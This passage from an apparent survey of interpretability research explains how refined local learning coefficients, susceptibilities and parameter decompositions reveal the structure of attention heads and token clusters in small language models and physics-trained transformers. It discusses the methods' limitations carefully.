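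The small language model's whole training run used about 5 billion tokens, while Liu and colleagues sampled checkpoints roughly every 20 billion, so all the stages that Hoogland and colleagues identified would fit between two of those checkpoints. An induction circuit can copy strings, so the early appearance of copying is compatible with the LLC results. To find out whether the LLC changes when named skills appear, researchers would have to measure both in the same model, at checkpoints close enough together to show the order.

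## Sorting attention heads by how their complexity changes during training

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the complexity of each of the 16 attention heads in a small language model during training. Hoogland and colleagues had previously divided this model's training into five stages. Heads with similar complexity curves generally had similar functions.

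### Measuring one component on one kind of data

The weight-refined LLC measures a single component of a network by letting its parameters, v, vary while all the others, u, stay fixed at their checkpoint values. The data-refined LLC uses the same checkpoint but calculates the loss on a different data distribution, such as computer code. Combining the two shows how precisely one head's parameters need to be set for one kind of data.

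The volume law keeps its form, but the volume now covers only the component's parameters and the loss comes from the chosen data. The sampler draws from

p(v) ∝ exp(−nβ · L′(u*, v) − (γ/2) · |v − v*|²)

where L′ is the loss on those data. In practice, Wang and colleagues run SGLD as before but drop the part of each update that would move parameters outside the component. Batches of the chosen data supply both the gradients and the recorded losses.

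The refined LLCs of a network's components do not add up to the LLC of the whole. For the loss (u + v)², fixing either parameter leaves a squared loss in the other, so each parameter has a refined LLC of ½, and the whole also has an LLC of ½. For u²v² at the origin, changing one parameter while the other is zero does not change the loss, so each has a refined LLC of 0, but the whole has an LLC of ½. A head's refined LLC therefore depends on the rest of the network and can change because a different head changed.

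These estimates also share the weaknesses of the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues rely on the order of the heads' estimates, not their size, but they used strong localization (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), so differences in steepness could also affect the order. Data refinement makes the checkpoint even less likely to be a minimum, because training did not minimise the loss on the new data.

### Recovering head types from the curves

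The heads' curves looked alike at the start of training and then diverged. To test whether the differences were meaningful, Wang and colleagues classified each head by its behaviour at the end of training, without using the LLC.

| Type | Heads | What the head does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2, in the first layer | Attends mainly to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 1, in the first layer | Attends mainly to the current token |
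| Induction | 2, in the second layer | Continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram | 5 in the first layer, 6 in the second | Predicts common groups of tokens, which need not be adjacent |

They identified the previous-token and induction heads with standard scores. For each head, they also collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most when they ablated it by replacing its output with its average over the dataset. A program compared these cases with templates for repeated sequences, matching brackets and common phrases, and the researchers inspected those that matched no template.

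Four clustering algorithms then received each head's complexity curves over training, for ordinary text and for code, but not its type. In the second layer, all four separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. Eight heads form 28 possible pairs, and only one contains both induction heads, so this match is unlikely to be luck.

The clusters matched the head types less well in the first layer. When the algorithms formed two clusters, they grouped one multigram head, 0:0, with the previous-token and current-token heads (the labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero). This may be because head 0:0 attended mostly to spaces partway through training and became an ordinary multigram head only later. Its complexity curve may therefore have reflected a real difference that a label based on final behaviour left out.

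With more clusters, the second layer's multigram heads split into pairs. One pair specialises in opening and closing symbols or words, such as brackets and "neither … nor", but another split had no obvious meaning. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, because the standard measures of cluster quality worked poorly with only eight curves per layer. The algorithms needed no labels, but the researchers knew the head types, which may have influenced their choice.

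The result mostly replicated in three further training runs. Using clusters fitted to the first run, the new heads were usually grouped with others of their type, though in one run a previous-token head was grouped with the current-token heads. The circuits also differed between runs, and some runs developed only one induction head and one previous-token head.

In some of these runs, the LLC of the whole network did not fall during the third stage, although it had fallen in all five of Hoogland and colleagues' runs. But the curves of the multigram heads always began to fall after the second stage. The network-wide fall may therefore come from multigram heads becoming simpler, and may disappear when other heads gain enough complexity to offset it.

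The final values also fit the idea that the LLC measures information. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams tended to have higher refined LLCs. The induction heads and the main bracket-matching head, whose behaviour follows a short rule, had lower ones.

### Telling two induction heads apart

At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues then measured all the heads on code from GitHub. They expected this to raise the values of the induction heads, because code often repeats variable names and syntax, and to lower those of multigram heads that had learned phrases rare in code. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads also differed on code, with head 1:6 having a much higher value than head 1:7.

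This suggested that head 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code. To check, Wang and colleagues ablated each head and read the examples where predictions worsened most. The examples for head 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters than those for head 1:7, and seemed more structural. These results support the interpretation, but they rely on people judging selected examples.

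The curves on code also suggested that head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before head 1:6. Wang and colleagues checked this timing more quantitatively by ablating one induction head, so that any remaining ability to use earlier text should come mostly from the other. They tracked this ability by comparing early and late tokens, as Hoogland and colleagues did, and its main improvement coincided with the peak in the remaining head's curve.

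Changing the data was much less informative when measuring the whole network. On scientific abstracts, children's stories and several human languages, the curves looked like the original shifted up or down. Only programming languages gave a clearly different shape. The useful result came from measuring individual heads on data the researchers had chosen with a particular question in mind.

### The route to a new circuit

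A one-layer transformer can predict simple multigrams, but more complex ones may require heads in different layers to work together. Wang and colleagues knew that the two-layer model behaved much like a one-layer model until about the third stage, so they guessed that heads in different layers would start working together around then. They thought this might displace some of the simple multigrams the heads had already learned.

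To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the target for a data-refined LLC. The loss was the divergence between the one-layer and two-layer models' predictions, so the LLC reflected only patterns that a one-layer model could learn. The heads' curves on this target resembled their ordinary curves early in training, but fell behind the ordinary ones from about the third stage.

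The gap became especially large for the first layer's multigram heads. This was surprising because ablation showed that the heads helped predict multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were ceasing to predict simple multigrams and starting to pass information to the second layer. They investigated this in three ways.

- They read the examples that ablation affected most. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "transformation". By the end of training, it helped close brackets, as did head 1:5 in the second layer.
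- They wrote artificial sentences with parentheses and ablated the first layer's multigram heads, but passed the effect only to head 1:5. When the brackets were nested, this began to increase the loss at about the predicted time. For single pairs of brackets, the effect was small by the end of training.
- They calculated from the weights how strongly the second layer's multigram heads read from those in the first. These connections grew together during the fourth stage.

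Wang and colleagues call the result the multigram circuit. To their knowledge, it is the first circuit for matching nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. The evidence for cooperation is strongest for head 1:5, where they intervened on the connection. The claim that the other multigram heads cooperate in the same way depends more on the connection strengths, which show that one head can read from another but not how it uses the information.

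The LLC curves revealed an unexpected group of heads and a point in training to examine. People proposed the hypothesis about cooperation, made the one-layer comparison, read the examples and ran the test with brackets.

### Comparison with curvature and ablation

Wang and colleagues also tracked simpler measurements, some for each head and some only for the whole network.

| Measurement | What it detected | Weakness |
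|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | Two stage boundaries and some of the differences between head types | Noisy curves; one induction head resembled the multigram heads |
| Trace of the Fisher information | Much the same as the Hessian trace for the whole network | Even noisier |
| Rank of the Hessian | No clear stages | Depended on an arbitrary cutoff for treating curvature as zero |
| Increase in loss after ablating a head | Previous-token heads, one induction head and the unusual history of head 0:0 | The other induction head and the current-token head stood out less |

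They concluded that the refined LLC gave the clearest overall picture, but they compared the methods mostly by eye. Ablation takes less compute and showed the early role of head 0:0 more clearly. It can replace a head's output with zero, with an average, or with the head's output on another input. The last version ranked the heads at the end of training in almost the same order as the refined LLC, and the Hessian trace gave a similar ranking.

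A method that needs less compute would therefore have been enough to rank the heads of a finished network. The advantage of the refined LLC was in the shapes of its curves during training. The similar ranking from the Hessian trace is reassuring because the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes, but we would also expect it if strong localization made the LLC estimates sensitive to steepness.

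### Specialisation in transformers that sort lists

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) studied how attention heads specialise in a network simple enough to interpret from its weights. They measured the LLC of the whole network, so their work tests whether specialisation changes that LLC, not whether separate LLC curves for each head can identify types of head.

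The main model has one layer and two heads. It receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50 in random order and outputs them from smallest to largest. After outputting a number, it should attend to the next-larger number in the list and copy it. Multiplying a head's weight matrices together gives one table showing which numbers the head attends to and another showing which it copies.

The LLC rose quickly while the model learned to sort, then levelled off while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, the heads divided the numbers into separate ranges, and the LLC fell. Urdshals and Urdshals infer that dividing the work is a simpler solution than having both heads cover the same numbers. The LLC also fell when they trained without weight decay, so the simplification does not depend on it. However, it fell slightly in a model with a single head, which cannot divide the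 work, so some of the fall may have a different cause.

The total rank of the heads' matrices is another measure of complexity. In a version of the model without layer normalisation, weight decay reduced this rank while sorting accuracy was still only 20%. The LLC began to fall later, when the heads divided the numbers among themselves. In this case, the LLC followed the change in the solution more closely than the rank did.

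The training data affected which kind of specialisation appeared. In the original lists, neighbouring numbers in the sorted order were 4.7 apart on average. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed lists with wide gaps until the average was 2.2, the model went through a further change. One head's share of the numbers shrank until the other head copied the whole range. The first head then began to lower the probability of the numbers it attended to. Researchers had previously seen this behaviour, called copy suppression, in the language model GPT-2.

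The LLC fell further as the first head's share shrank, and the model became worse at sorting lists with wide gaps, so its simpler solution was also more specialised. Similarly, the earlier regression transformer became less robust to large inputs while its LLC fell. Ablating the suppressing head slightly increased the model's loss but did not change its accuracy. The head made the model slightly more confident in its answers, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 suggested that such heads reduce overconfidence.

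Both the average gap and the spread of the gaps mattered. Among datasets with similar averages, those with the least variation led one head to do almost all the sorting. More variation produced copy suppression, and still more led the heads to divide the numbers between them. Urdshals and Urdshals used the weight tables, rather than the LLC, to identify these behaviors, and the tables also helped them place the stage boundaries. They say that turning points in the measurements alone would not have revealed the period of overlapping heads as a separate stage.

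### Deriving modules from degeneracy

Clustering heads cannot show that a head is the right unit to study. A transformer's designers choose the number of heads before training, and training might spread one computation across several heads or put several computations in the same head.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed finding the units from degeneracy itself. They began by changing the loss. The ordinary LLC counts a change of parameters as free if it leaves the average loss unchanged, even if the network's outputs are different. They instead use a behavioural loss, which compares the outputs of the altered network, f_w, with those of the original, f_w*:

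L_B(w) = average over inputs x of |f_w(x) − f_w*(x)|²

This loss is zero at the original parameters and cannot be negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum. That removes one of the main problems with estimating the LLC during training.

They also measure the exponent at a finite tolerance instead of letting the tolerance go to zero:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

The exponent λ(ε) can depend on the scale ε. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, it is close to ¼ when ε is much larger than 0.0001, because the fourth-power term dominates. When ε is much smaller than 0.0001, the squared term dominates and the exponent is close to ½. Bushnaq and colleagues call twice λ(ε), calculated with the behavioural loss, the effective parameter count. They leave open how to choose ε, but suggest a value that suits the question, such as the variation between training runs.

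Their argument about modules concerns how free directions, along which parameters can move without changing the loss, combine across parts of a network. If two parts are completely separate, moving along a free direction in one doesn't affect the free directions in the other, so the total freedom within the parts is the sum of the two. If the parts are connected, a change in one may alter an activation that the other uses, and some combinations of changes are then no longer free. The loss u²v² is an extreme case, since moving either parameter alone from the origin leaves the loss at zero but moving both raises it.

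Each activation that carries information between the parts therefore removes some freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate how this depends on the weight w of the connection. Relative to a connection with weight 1, it removes a fraction

1 − 2 · log w / log ε

of the freedom, for weights between √ε and 1. With ε = 0.0001, a weight of 0.1 counts half as much as a weight of 1, so two such connections have the same effect as one at full strength. A weight of 0.01 counts for nothing. This suggests a way to find modules, which is to divide the network so that the total strength of the connections between the parts, measured on this logarithmic scale, is as small as possible.

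The argument implies that modular networks should tend to have lower LLCs, so learning might favour them. Bushnaq and colleagues present this as a heuristic that holds only if all else is equal. The argument does not count the freedoms that come from changing the connections themselves, and it assumes that different connections impose independent constraints. Networks may also have many more non-modular solutions than modular ones.

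### Tests on toy networks and language models

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned part of this theory into a practical method. In each layer, they discard directions in which the activations hardly vary or that hardly affect the next layer. They rotate the remaining directions to make the interactions between layers as sparse as possible, then measure the strength of each interaction. An algorithm divides the resulting graph into groups with relatively few connections between them.

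The method had some success on toy networks. In one modular addition transformer, the groups mostly matched the frequencies the network used for addition. But the researchers had picked the clearest of five networks and tuned the grouping for it, and they judged the method unreliable overall. In small image classifiers, the method isolated a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. Correcting that feature in one classifier raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

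The method did not work on language models. In GPT-2 small (85 million parameters), the directions it found were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, which ignores how directions affect later layers. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most others had no clear meaning. The researchers also found no evidence of modules.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it allows no more features than a layer has dimensions. If language models store features in superposition, as in the packing model, no rotation of the activations can separate them all. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this method than against the link between modularity and degeneracy. The method also accounts for only some of the freedoms in the theory and uses a simplified search for modules.

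### Decomposing the parameters themselves

Later work drops the limit on the number of features and divides a network's parameters instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that searches for parts of the parameters that can be removed on some inputs without affecting the output. These parts are degenerate directions for a subset of the data. Wang and colleagues choose a subset, such as code, and measure degeneracy on it, whereas this method finds the subsets and the directions together.

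Researchers tested the 2025 versions mainly on toy models. 

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a newer version to a full language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

 They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to one other. Training adjusts the pieces to meet these conditions:

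- together they add up to the original parameters;
- as few as possible matter for any one input;
- removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged.

The last condition requires the network to behave the same on a given input throughout a region of parameter space, which connects the method to degeneracy. An optimiser searches for the most damaging combinations of removals, and training penalises the damage they cause. The method does not require an estimate of the LLC.

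The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. In a separate test, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that the number in use depends more on the network than on how many pieces are available. People or language models still have to read examples to work out what each piece does.

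The pieces are not yet a faithful replacement for the network. Keeping only the pieces the method marked as relevant raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The outputs also changed drastically when the search for damaging removals ran for 160 steps instead of 20.

Even so, the results challenge the use of heads as units. In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, every piece that determines where heads attend spanned more than one head. One head looked like a typical previous-token head, but a pair of pieces spanning several heads produced much of the attention to recent tokens. Removing that pair's contribution eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Their model is larger than the one Wang and colleagues studied and has a different architecture,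 so Wang and colleagues' head types may still be sound. But if heads also share computations in the smaller model, the curve for one head may reflect only its part of a computation.

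## Grouping data and components by how a language model responds to shifts in its data

Measuring attention heads on code instead of ordinary text separated two induction heads that had otherwise looked almost the same. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalised this comparison in *Structural Inference*. They shift the training data slightly in many directions, estimate how each head responds, and look for heads that respond alike and data that produce similar responses. They call the response a susceptibility, after magnetic susceptibility, which measures how strongly a material magnetises in a weak field.

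### From a small shift to a covariance

The method starts with an observable A(w), which can be any number computed from the parameters w. To shift the data, replace a small fraction h of the training distribution with other data, such as legal opinions. If L is the loss on the original data and L′ is the loss on the new data, the loss on the mixture is

L(w) + h · ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

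The localized posterior depends on the loss, so the posterior average of the observable, ⟨A⟩, changes with h. The susceptibility is the rate of this change at h = 0, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨A⟩/dh

Measuring this directly would take a new round of sampling for every dataset, but a short calculation avoids that. The shift multiplies the posterior weight of each parameter setting by exp(−nβ · h · ΔL(w)), which is about 1 − nβ · h · ΔL(w) when h is small. Averaging A with the new weights, and dividing by their total, gives

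⟨A⟩ₕ ≈ (⟨A⟩ − nβh · ⟨A · ΔL⟩) / (1 − nβh · ⟨ΔL⟩)

≈ ⟨A⟩ − nβh · (⟨A · ΔL⟩ − ⟨A⟩ · ⟨ΔL⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of A and ΔL, so

χ = −Cov(A, ΔL)

If A tends to be high at parameters that do relatively badly on the new data, shifting towards those data makes such parameters less probable and lowers the average of A. The covariance involves only the original posterior, so researchers can reuse one set of samples for any number of data shifts.

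To study an attention head, Baker and colleagues let only that head's parameters vary and use the rise in the overall loss as the observable. The average rise, multiplied by nβ, is the head's refined LLC. The susceptibility is therefore closely related to how fast that LLC changes as the data shift.

The smallest possible shift gives extra weight to one token in one context. ΔL is then the loss on that token minus the average loss. The table shows three sampled settings of a head's parameters, with invented values for two tokens.

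| Sample | Rise in overall loss | Token 1: loss minus average | Token 2: loss minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For token 1, the products of the two columns are −0.01, 0.04 and 0.30, which average 0.11. Subtracting 0.3 × 0.2 leaves a covariance of 0.05, so the susceptibility is −0.05. For token 2, the average product is 0.01 and the susceptibility is +0.05.

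Reweighting the samples confirms the second result. With nβ = 30 and h = 0.001, the extra weight on token 2 raises the average of the first column from 0.3 to 0.3015. Dividing the increase by nβh = 0.03 gives 0.05.

Changes to the head that damage the model overall also make token 1 harder to predict, as one would expect if the head helps predict it. Baker and colleagues call this expression. The same changes make token 2 easier to predict, which they call suppression. They apply these terms after subtracting each head's average susceptibility over all tokens, because part of the susceptibility is the same for every token.

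### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer language model whose five stages and 16 heads earlier studies had described. They shifted the training text towards particular sources, including GitHub code, patents, legal opinions, Enron emails and mathematics problems. They replaced only 10% of the text each time, because a larger shift might mean the checkpoint was no longer near a minimum of the loss. They warn against comparing the size of responses to different datasets, since some differ from the training text much more than others.

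They also computed susceptibilities for 20,000 individual tokens from each source. Averaging these over a dataset should reproduce the response to the whole dataset, apart from a factor of 10 that comes from the 10% mixture. The measured factor was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

The token results form a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. Baker and colleagues ran principal component analysis on each layer's part of the table. The second component separated the known induction circuit from the other heads. It had positive weights on the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in the first layer, and on the two induction heads in the second layer. Its weights on all the other heads were negative. The same division appeared in three further training runs, in which different heads had these roles. This separation is cleaner than the clustering of LLC curves,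 which had grouped a multigram head with the previous-token heads.

The researchers used a list of head types to interpret the analysis but not to run it, and they already knew which heads formed the circuit. To interpret the components, they sorted tokens into six patterns defined by simple rules, such as the start of a word, a closing bracket, or an induction pattern (an uncommon pair of tokens that has already appeared in the text). Induction patterns were common at one end of the second component, and word endings were common at the other. The third component was more loosely connected to closing brackets. Earlier work had linked three of its five positively weighted heads to bracket matching.

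The second component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second layer. The first component accounts for 95% and 99%, respectively, and has similar weights on every head. It separates word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets from word starts and spaces, so Baker and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model's ability to divide text into words.

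The way they estimate susceptibilities may also contribute to this component. They sample one head's parameters to obtain ⟨A · ΔL⟩ and ⟨A⟩, but take ⟨ΔL⟩ from a separate run in which all the parameters vary. The estimate is therefore

−Cov(A, ΔL) + ⟨A⟩ · (⟨ΔL⟩ with all parameters varying − ⟨ΔL⟩ with one head varying)

The second term is larger for tokens that become especially hard to predict when the whole model is disturbed. This depends more on the token than on the head, so the term would push a token's values in the same direction in every column. It could produce a large first component even if the heads had little in common.

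Susceptibilities also differ from the effects of ablating a head. For two heads and two datasets, Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss when they set the head's output to zero, and found a correlation close to zero in every case. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities add new information. The low correlation also means that a strongly negative susceptibility does not show that the prediction depends on the head, though readers might naturally take "expression" to mean that.

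The susceptibilities depend on context in sensible ways. For the token "to" in scientific papers, one head's susceptibilities were positive when the token was the English word and negative when it was in a mathematical typesetting command. Another head's susceptibilities differed between slashes in web addresses and slashes in phrases like "saving/committing".

The token measurements took about 200 GPU-hours for a single checkpoint, far more than training the whole model. Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as the main limitation and say that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is still poorly understood.

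### Watching token groups form during training

If tokens that a model handles in similar ways have similar susceptibilities, groups of tokens should visibly form as the model learns. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for these groups in the same model in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They described each of 260,000 tokens by its 16 susceptibilities, one per head, at four checkpoints. They then plotted the tokens with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours together while reducing the number of dimensions.

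The cloud is long and thin, and Wang and colleagues call it the "rainbow serpent" because they coloured the tokens by pattern. It is longest along the first principal component, which accounts for 99% of the variance at step 900 and 95% at the end of training.

| Step | Appearance of the cloud |
|---|---|
| 900 | Thin, with the patterns mostly mixed together |
| 9,000 | A cluster of spacing tokens has separated, but the rest is still mixed |
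| 17,500 | Thicker, with induction patterns on one side and word endings on the other |
| 49,900 | Bands of colour, with spacing tokens forming a fin |

The thickening between steps 9,000 and 17,500 coincides with the formation of the induction circuit. Over the same period, the share of variance among induction tokens along the second component rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the thickening is not just an artifact of the visualization. The average susceptibility of these tokens began to grow slowly around step 2,000, at about the same time as the connections between the heads that would form the circuit. Unlike the LLC of the whole network, the susceptibilities give some indication of what was forming, but only if someone first defines induction patterns and averages over them.

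The fin, which was new, consists of spaces, line breaks and tabs that come after other spacing tokens. Points farther out follow more spacing tokens on average, and some on the rim follow hundreds. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has developed a way to tell these tokens apart and count them, perhaps spread over many heads. They do not explain how it works and did not test it by intervening on the model. Their evidence shows that the response to a space varies with the number of spacing tokens before it, but does not show that the model counts them.

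The fin probably also depends on how this model's tokenizer splits text. Its small vocabulary often gives each space its own token, so long gaps become long runs of identical tokens. Pythia's vocabulary instead has single tokens for gaps of up to 24 spaces.

### What the projection can distort

A two-dimensional plot cannot preserve all the distances between points in 16 dimensions. UMAP keeps local neighbourhoods fairly well, but the distance between two separate groups may mean little. It also spreads points out evenly, which hides large differences in density in the original data. With too few neighbours per point, it can create clusters that do not exist. The familiar shape of a body with a fin is therefore not a reliable guide to the shape of the original data.

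Wang and colleagues redrew the cloud with neighbourhoods ranging from 15 points to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear in every version. They also plotted the average susceptibilities of spacing tokens directly, without UMAP, and again found that the averages changed with the number of preceding spaces.

The fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens sit in the middle of a dense cluster. The information that separates them lies in the fourth component or beyond, each of which accounts for at most 0.33% of the variance. UMAP therefore makes visible a small difference that the simpler plot does not show, but readers could easily overestimate its size from the UMAP picture.

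A fin appeared in all four training runs, but the spacing tokens separated from the main body during training in only two of them, and Wang and colleagues do not know why. The final grouping is therefore better supported than any particular account of how it formed. People also chose the token patterns used to colour the cloud, and without a colour for spacing tokens, it would have been much harder to notice what the fin contained.

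### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) replaced visual inspection with a clustering algorithm and moved to a larger model, Pythia-14M. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 sources, 780,000 in all, and measured the susceptibility of 32 components to each token. They then subtracted each token's average susceptibility across the components, which largely removes the shared response that dominated the earlier results, including any part that came from the estimator.

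The algorithm links each token to the 45 others with the most similar susceptibilities. It then searches this network for groups with low conductance, meaning few of a group's links lead outside it. Most early searches land in a large central mass with no clear boundary, which the algorithm sets aside before continuing. It found 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, together covering about 64% of the sample.

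Many clusters reflect how a token is used as well as which token it is. Asterisks for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Conversely, the letters h, u, y, o and w form a single cluster when they are variable names after a multiplication sign. Other clusters contain modal verbs, months and seasons, or the name inside a closing HTML tag.

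Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by breaking the statistics of text into modes, which are patterns that link a kind of context to a kind of continuation. Their example has three contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either can follow the third. One mode captures the average mix of continuations, and the other captures the contrast between a capitalised word and a new line. The third context does not contribute to this second mode.

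A token's susceptibility is provably a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, up to a constant. The weights depend only on the data and measure how much each mode accounts for that token in its context. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities, if the model responds to those reasons at all. This plausibly explains the clusters, but nobody can fully calculate the modes of real text to check whether each cluster matches one.

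### How far the clusters are interpretable

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the cluster descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them. One cluster in the published list has no description, so the figure of 510 interpretable clusters is slightly too high.

The main text also describes a closer check of 30 random clusters, but the appendix covers 12 clusters, with 30 examples from each. Only some of the 12 were chosen at random, while others had unusually varied tokens or illustrated a kind of meaning or grammar. In seven of them, including all the random ones, more than 90% of the examples fitted the description, and only one cluster scored below 75%. These scores leave out unclear examples. For a cluster of dashes, 25 examples fitted, two did not and three were unclear, so the score is 93%, but it would be 83% if the total included the unclear examples.

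These results make it likely that most clusters have a recognisable theme. But many of the themes are very simple, such as the word "States" after "United", and a group of identical tokens in similar contexts is easy to describe. Good descriptions alone do not show that the model has a separate mechanism for each cluster.

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M. They counted a feature as a match if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the examples they sampled from a cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Nearly all the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

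The overlap is encouraging because one method uses activations and the other uses how losses vary when the parameters change. But the comparison used about 98,000 features, and Gordon and colleagues do not report how often random groups of similar tokens would match one. Some matches also look accidental, since the same feature matches a journal's name in citation codes, the end of mathematics questions, and the digits "00" in other citation codes.

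The unmatched half could have several explanations:

- the pattern may exist in Pythia-14M but take a different form in Pythia-70M, or appear in a layer that the comparison left out;
- several features may together cover a cluster that no single one covers, since autoencoders describe each token with a combination of features but the algorithm puts it in one cluster;
- a feature may fall just short of the 80% threshold;
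- the autoencoders may have missed a real pattern, or the clustering may have produced a false one.

The match rate cannot distinguish between these cases. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading too much into it, and treat it as a sign that the methods broadly agree.

### Larger models and a test with plain noise

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters were peculiar to one small model by measuring the same tokens in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The tokens in each cluster still tended to be close together, with conductance well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens.

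Random sets are an easy standard to beat, because many clusters consist of a single token that recurs in similar contexts. A harder test would compare the clusters with other groups that share a token but differ in how it is used. The models had the same vocabulary and training text, so the result supports Gordon and colleagues' conclusion that the clusters reflect structure in the data. It does not show that the larger models use the same internal mechanisms.

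Rerunning the algorithm on the larger models gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, even though larger models should respond to more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest this happens because sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as the number of dimensions grows.

They also tested whether the susceptibilities depend on the loss landscape. Setting nβ to zero removes the loss from the localized posterior, so the sampler only adds random noise around the checkpoint. If the susceptibilities had stayed the same, there would be little reason to describe the method in terms of degeneracy.

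| | Localized posterior | Plain noise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Variance along the first component | 71% | 87% |
| Opening and closing quotation marks | Separate | Not separate |

The posterior therefore adds information, particularly about differences between components. But plain noise was enough to find 288 clusters, so a cluster's existence is not by itself evidence about the geometry of the loss.

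### Comparing examples with each other

Two related methods use the same covariance but compare examples instead of components. *The Loss Kernel*, by Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), measures how similar two examples z and z′ are to a trained network by

K(z, z′) = Cov(loss on z, loss on z′)

where the covariance is over perturbed parameters. If the same perturbations damage both predictions, the network presumably computes them in related ways. For the two tokens in the worked example, K is −0.013, so changes that hurt one prediction tend slightly to help the other. Adam, Furman and Hoogland used the kernel to map how Inception-v1, an image classifier, relates the pictures in the large ImageNet collection.

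Reversing the sign turns this quantity into a measure of influence. If the observable is the loss on a test example, and the data shift gives extra weight to one training example, the susceptibility estimates how much that extra weight would raise or lower the test loss. Researchers use such estimates for data attribution, the task of identifying which training examples are responsible for a prediction.

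An estimate of an example's influence from the finished network can miss that the example mattered mainly at one point in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, therefore treat influence as changing from one developmental stage to the next, so which data they credit with producing a capability depends on the stage at which they measure influence. They studied these changes in a toy model and in language models, where they also looked at how induction forms.

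### Physical data with known rules

Nobody has a complete list of the patterns in natural text, so it is hard to tell whether a susceptibility has picked out the right one. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, avoided this problem by training transformers on two simulated physical systems. The researchers knew the rules that generated the data, although not how the networks would learn them.

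The first system was a grid of 16 by 16 sites, each occupied with probability h. The dataset included only grids that percolated, meaning that a connected path of occupied sites ran from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million parameters was trained on grids with h between 0.35 and 0.6 to predict the sites one at a time.

Here the shift in the data is a small change in h itself. If K is the number of occupied sites in a grid, the susceptibility is, to a good approximation,

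χ(h) = −Cov(A, C) / (h(1 − h))

where C is the covariance between K and the model's loss across grids, and the outer covariance is over the sampled parameters. The observable A is the loss on grids with that value of h.

The overall susceptibility was negative for sparse grids and positive for dense ones, and moved towards zero during training. Hitchcock and colleagues interpreted this as the model adjusting to the full range of densities, which has little to do with percolation. They then kept only the part of C from critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to remain possible. This part was positive at every density and largest for sparse grids, which they took to mean that sparse grids would make percolation easier to learn.

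To test this, Hitchcock and colleagues retrained the model on data weighted towards sparse or dense grids. They judged each model by the height of the tallest connected cluster in the grids it generated. Models trained on a larger share of sparse grids learned faster, and those trained on a larger share of dense grids learned more slowly. This is stronger evidence than two changes happening at the same time, because the measurement led to a prediction about new training runs. It also suggests that susceptibilities could help in choosing training data, and another method, patterning, inverts them for this purpose. One of the simpler measures they tried, based on gradients, showed some of the same structure, but none of these measures led as clearly to the correct choice of data.

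In the second system, round particles fell and collided in a box, and a transformer predicted their positions and speeds a moment later. This system had no natural quantity like h to vary, so Hitchcock and colleagues multiplied the probability of each state x by exp(h · ψ(x)), where ψ is the total force of all collisions. Increasing h gives more weight to states with strong collisions.

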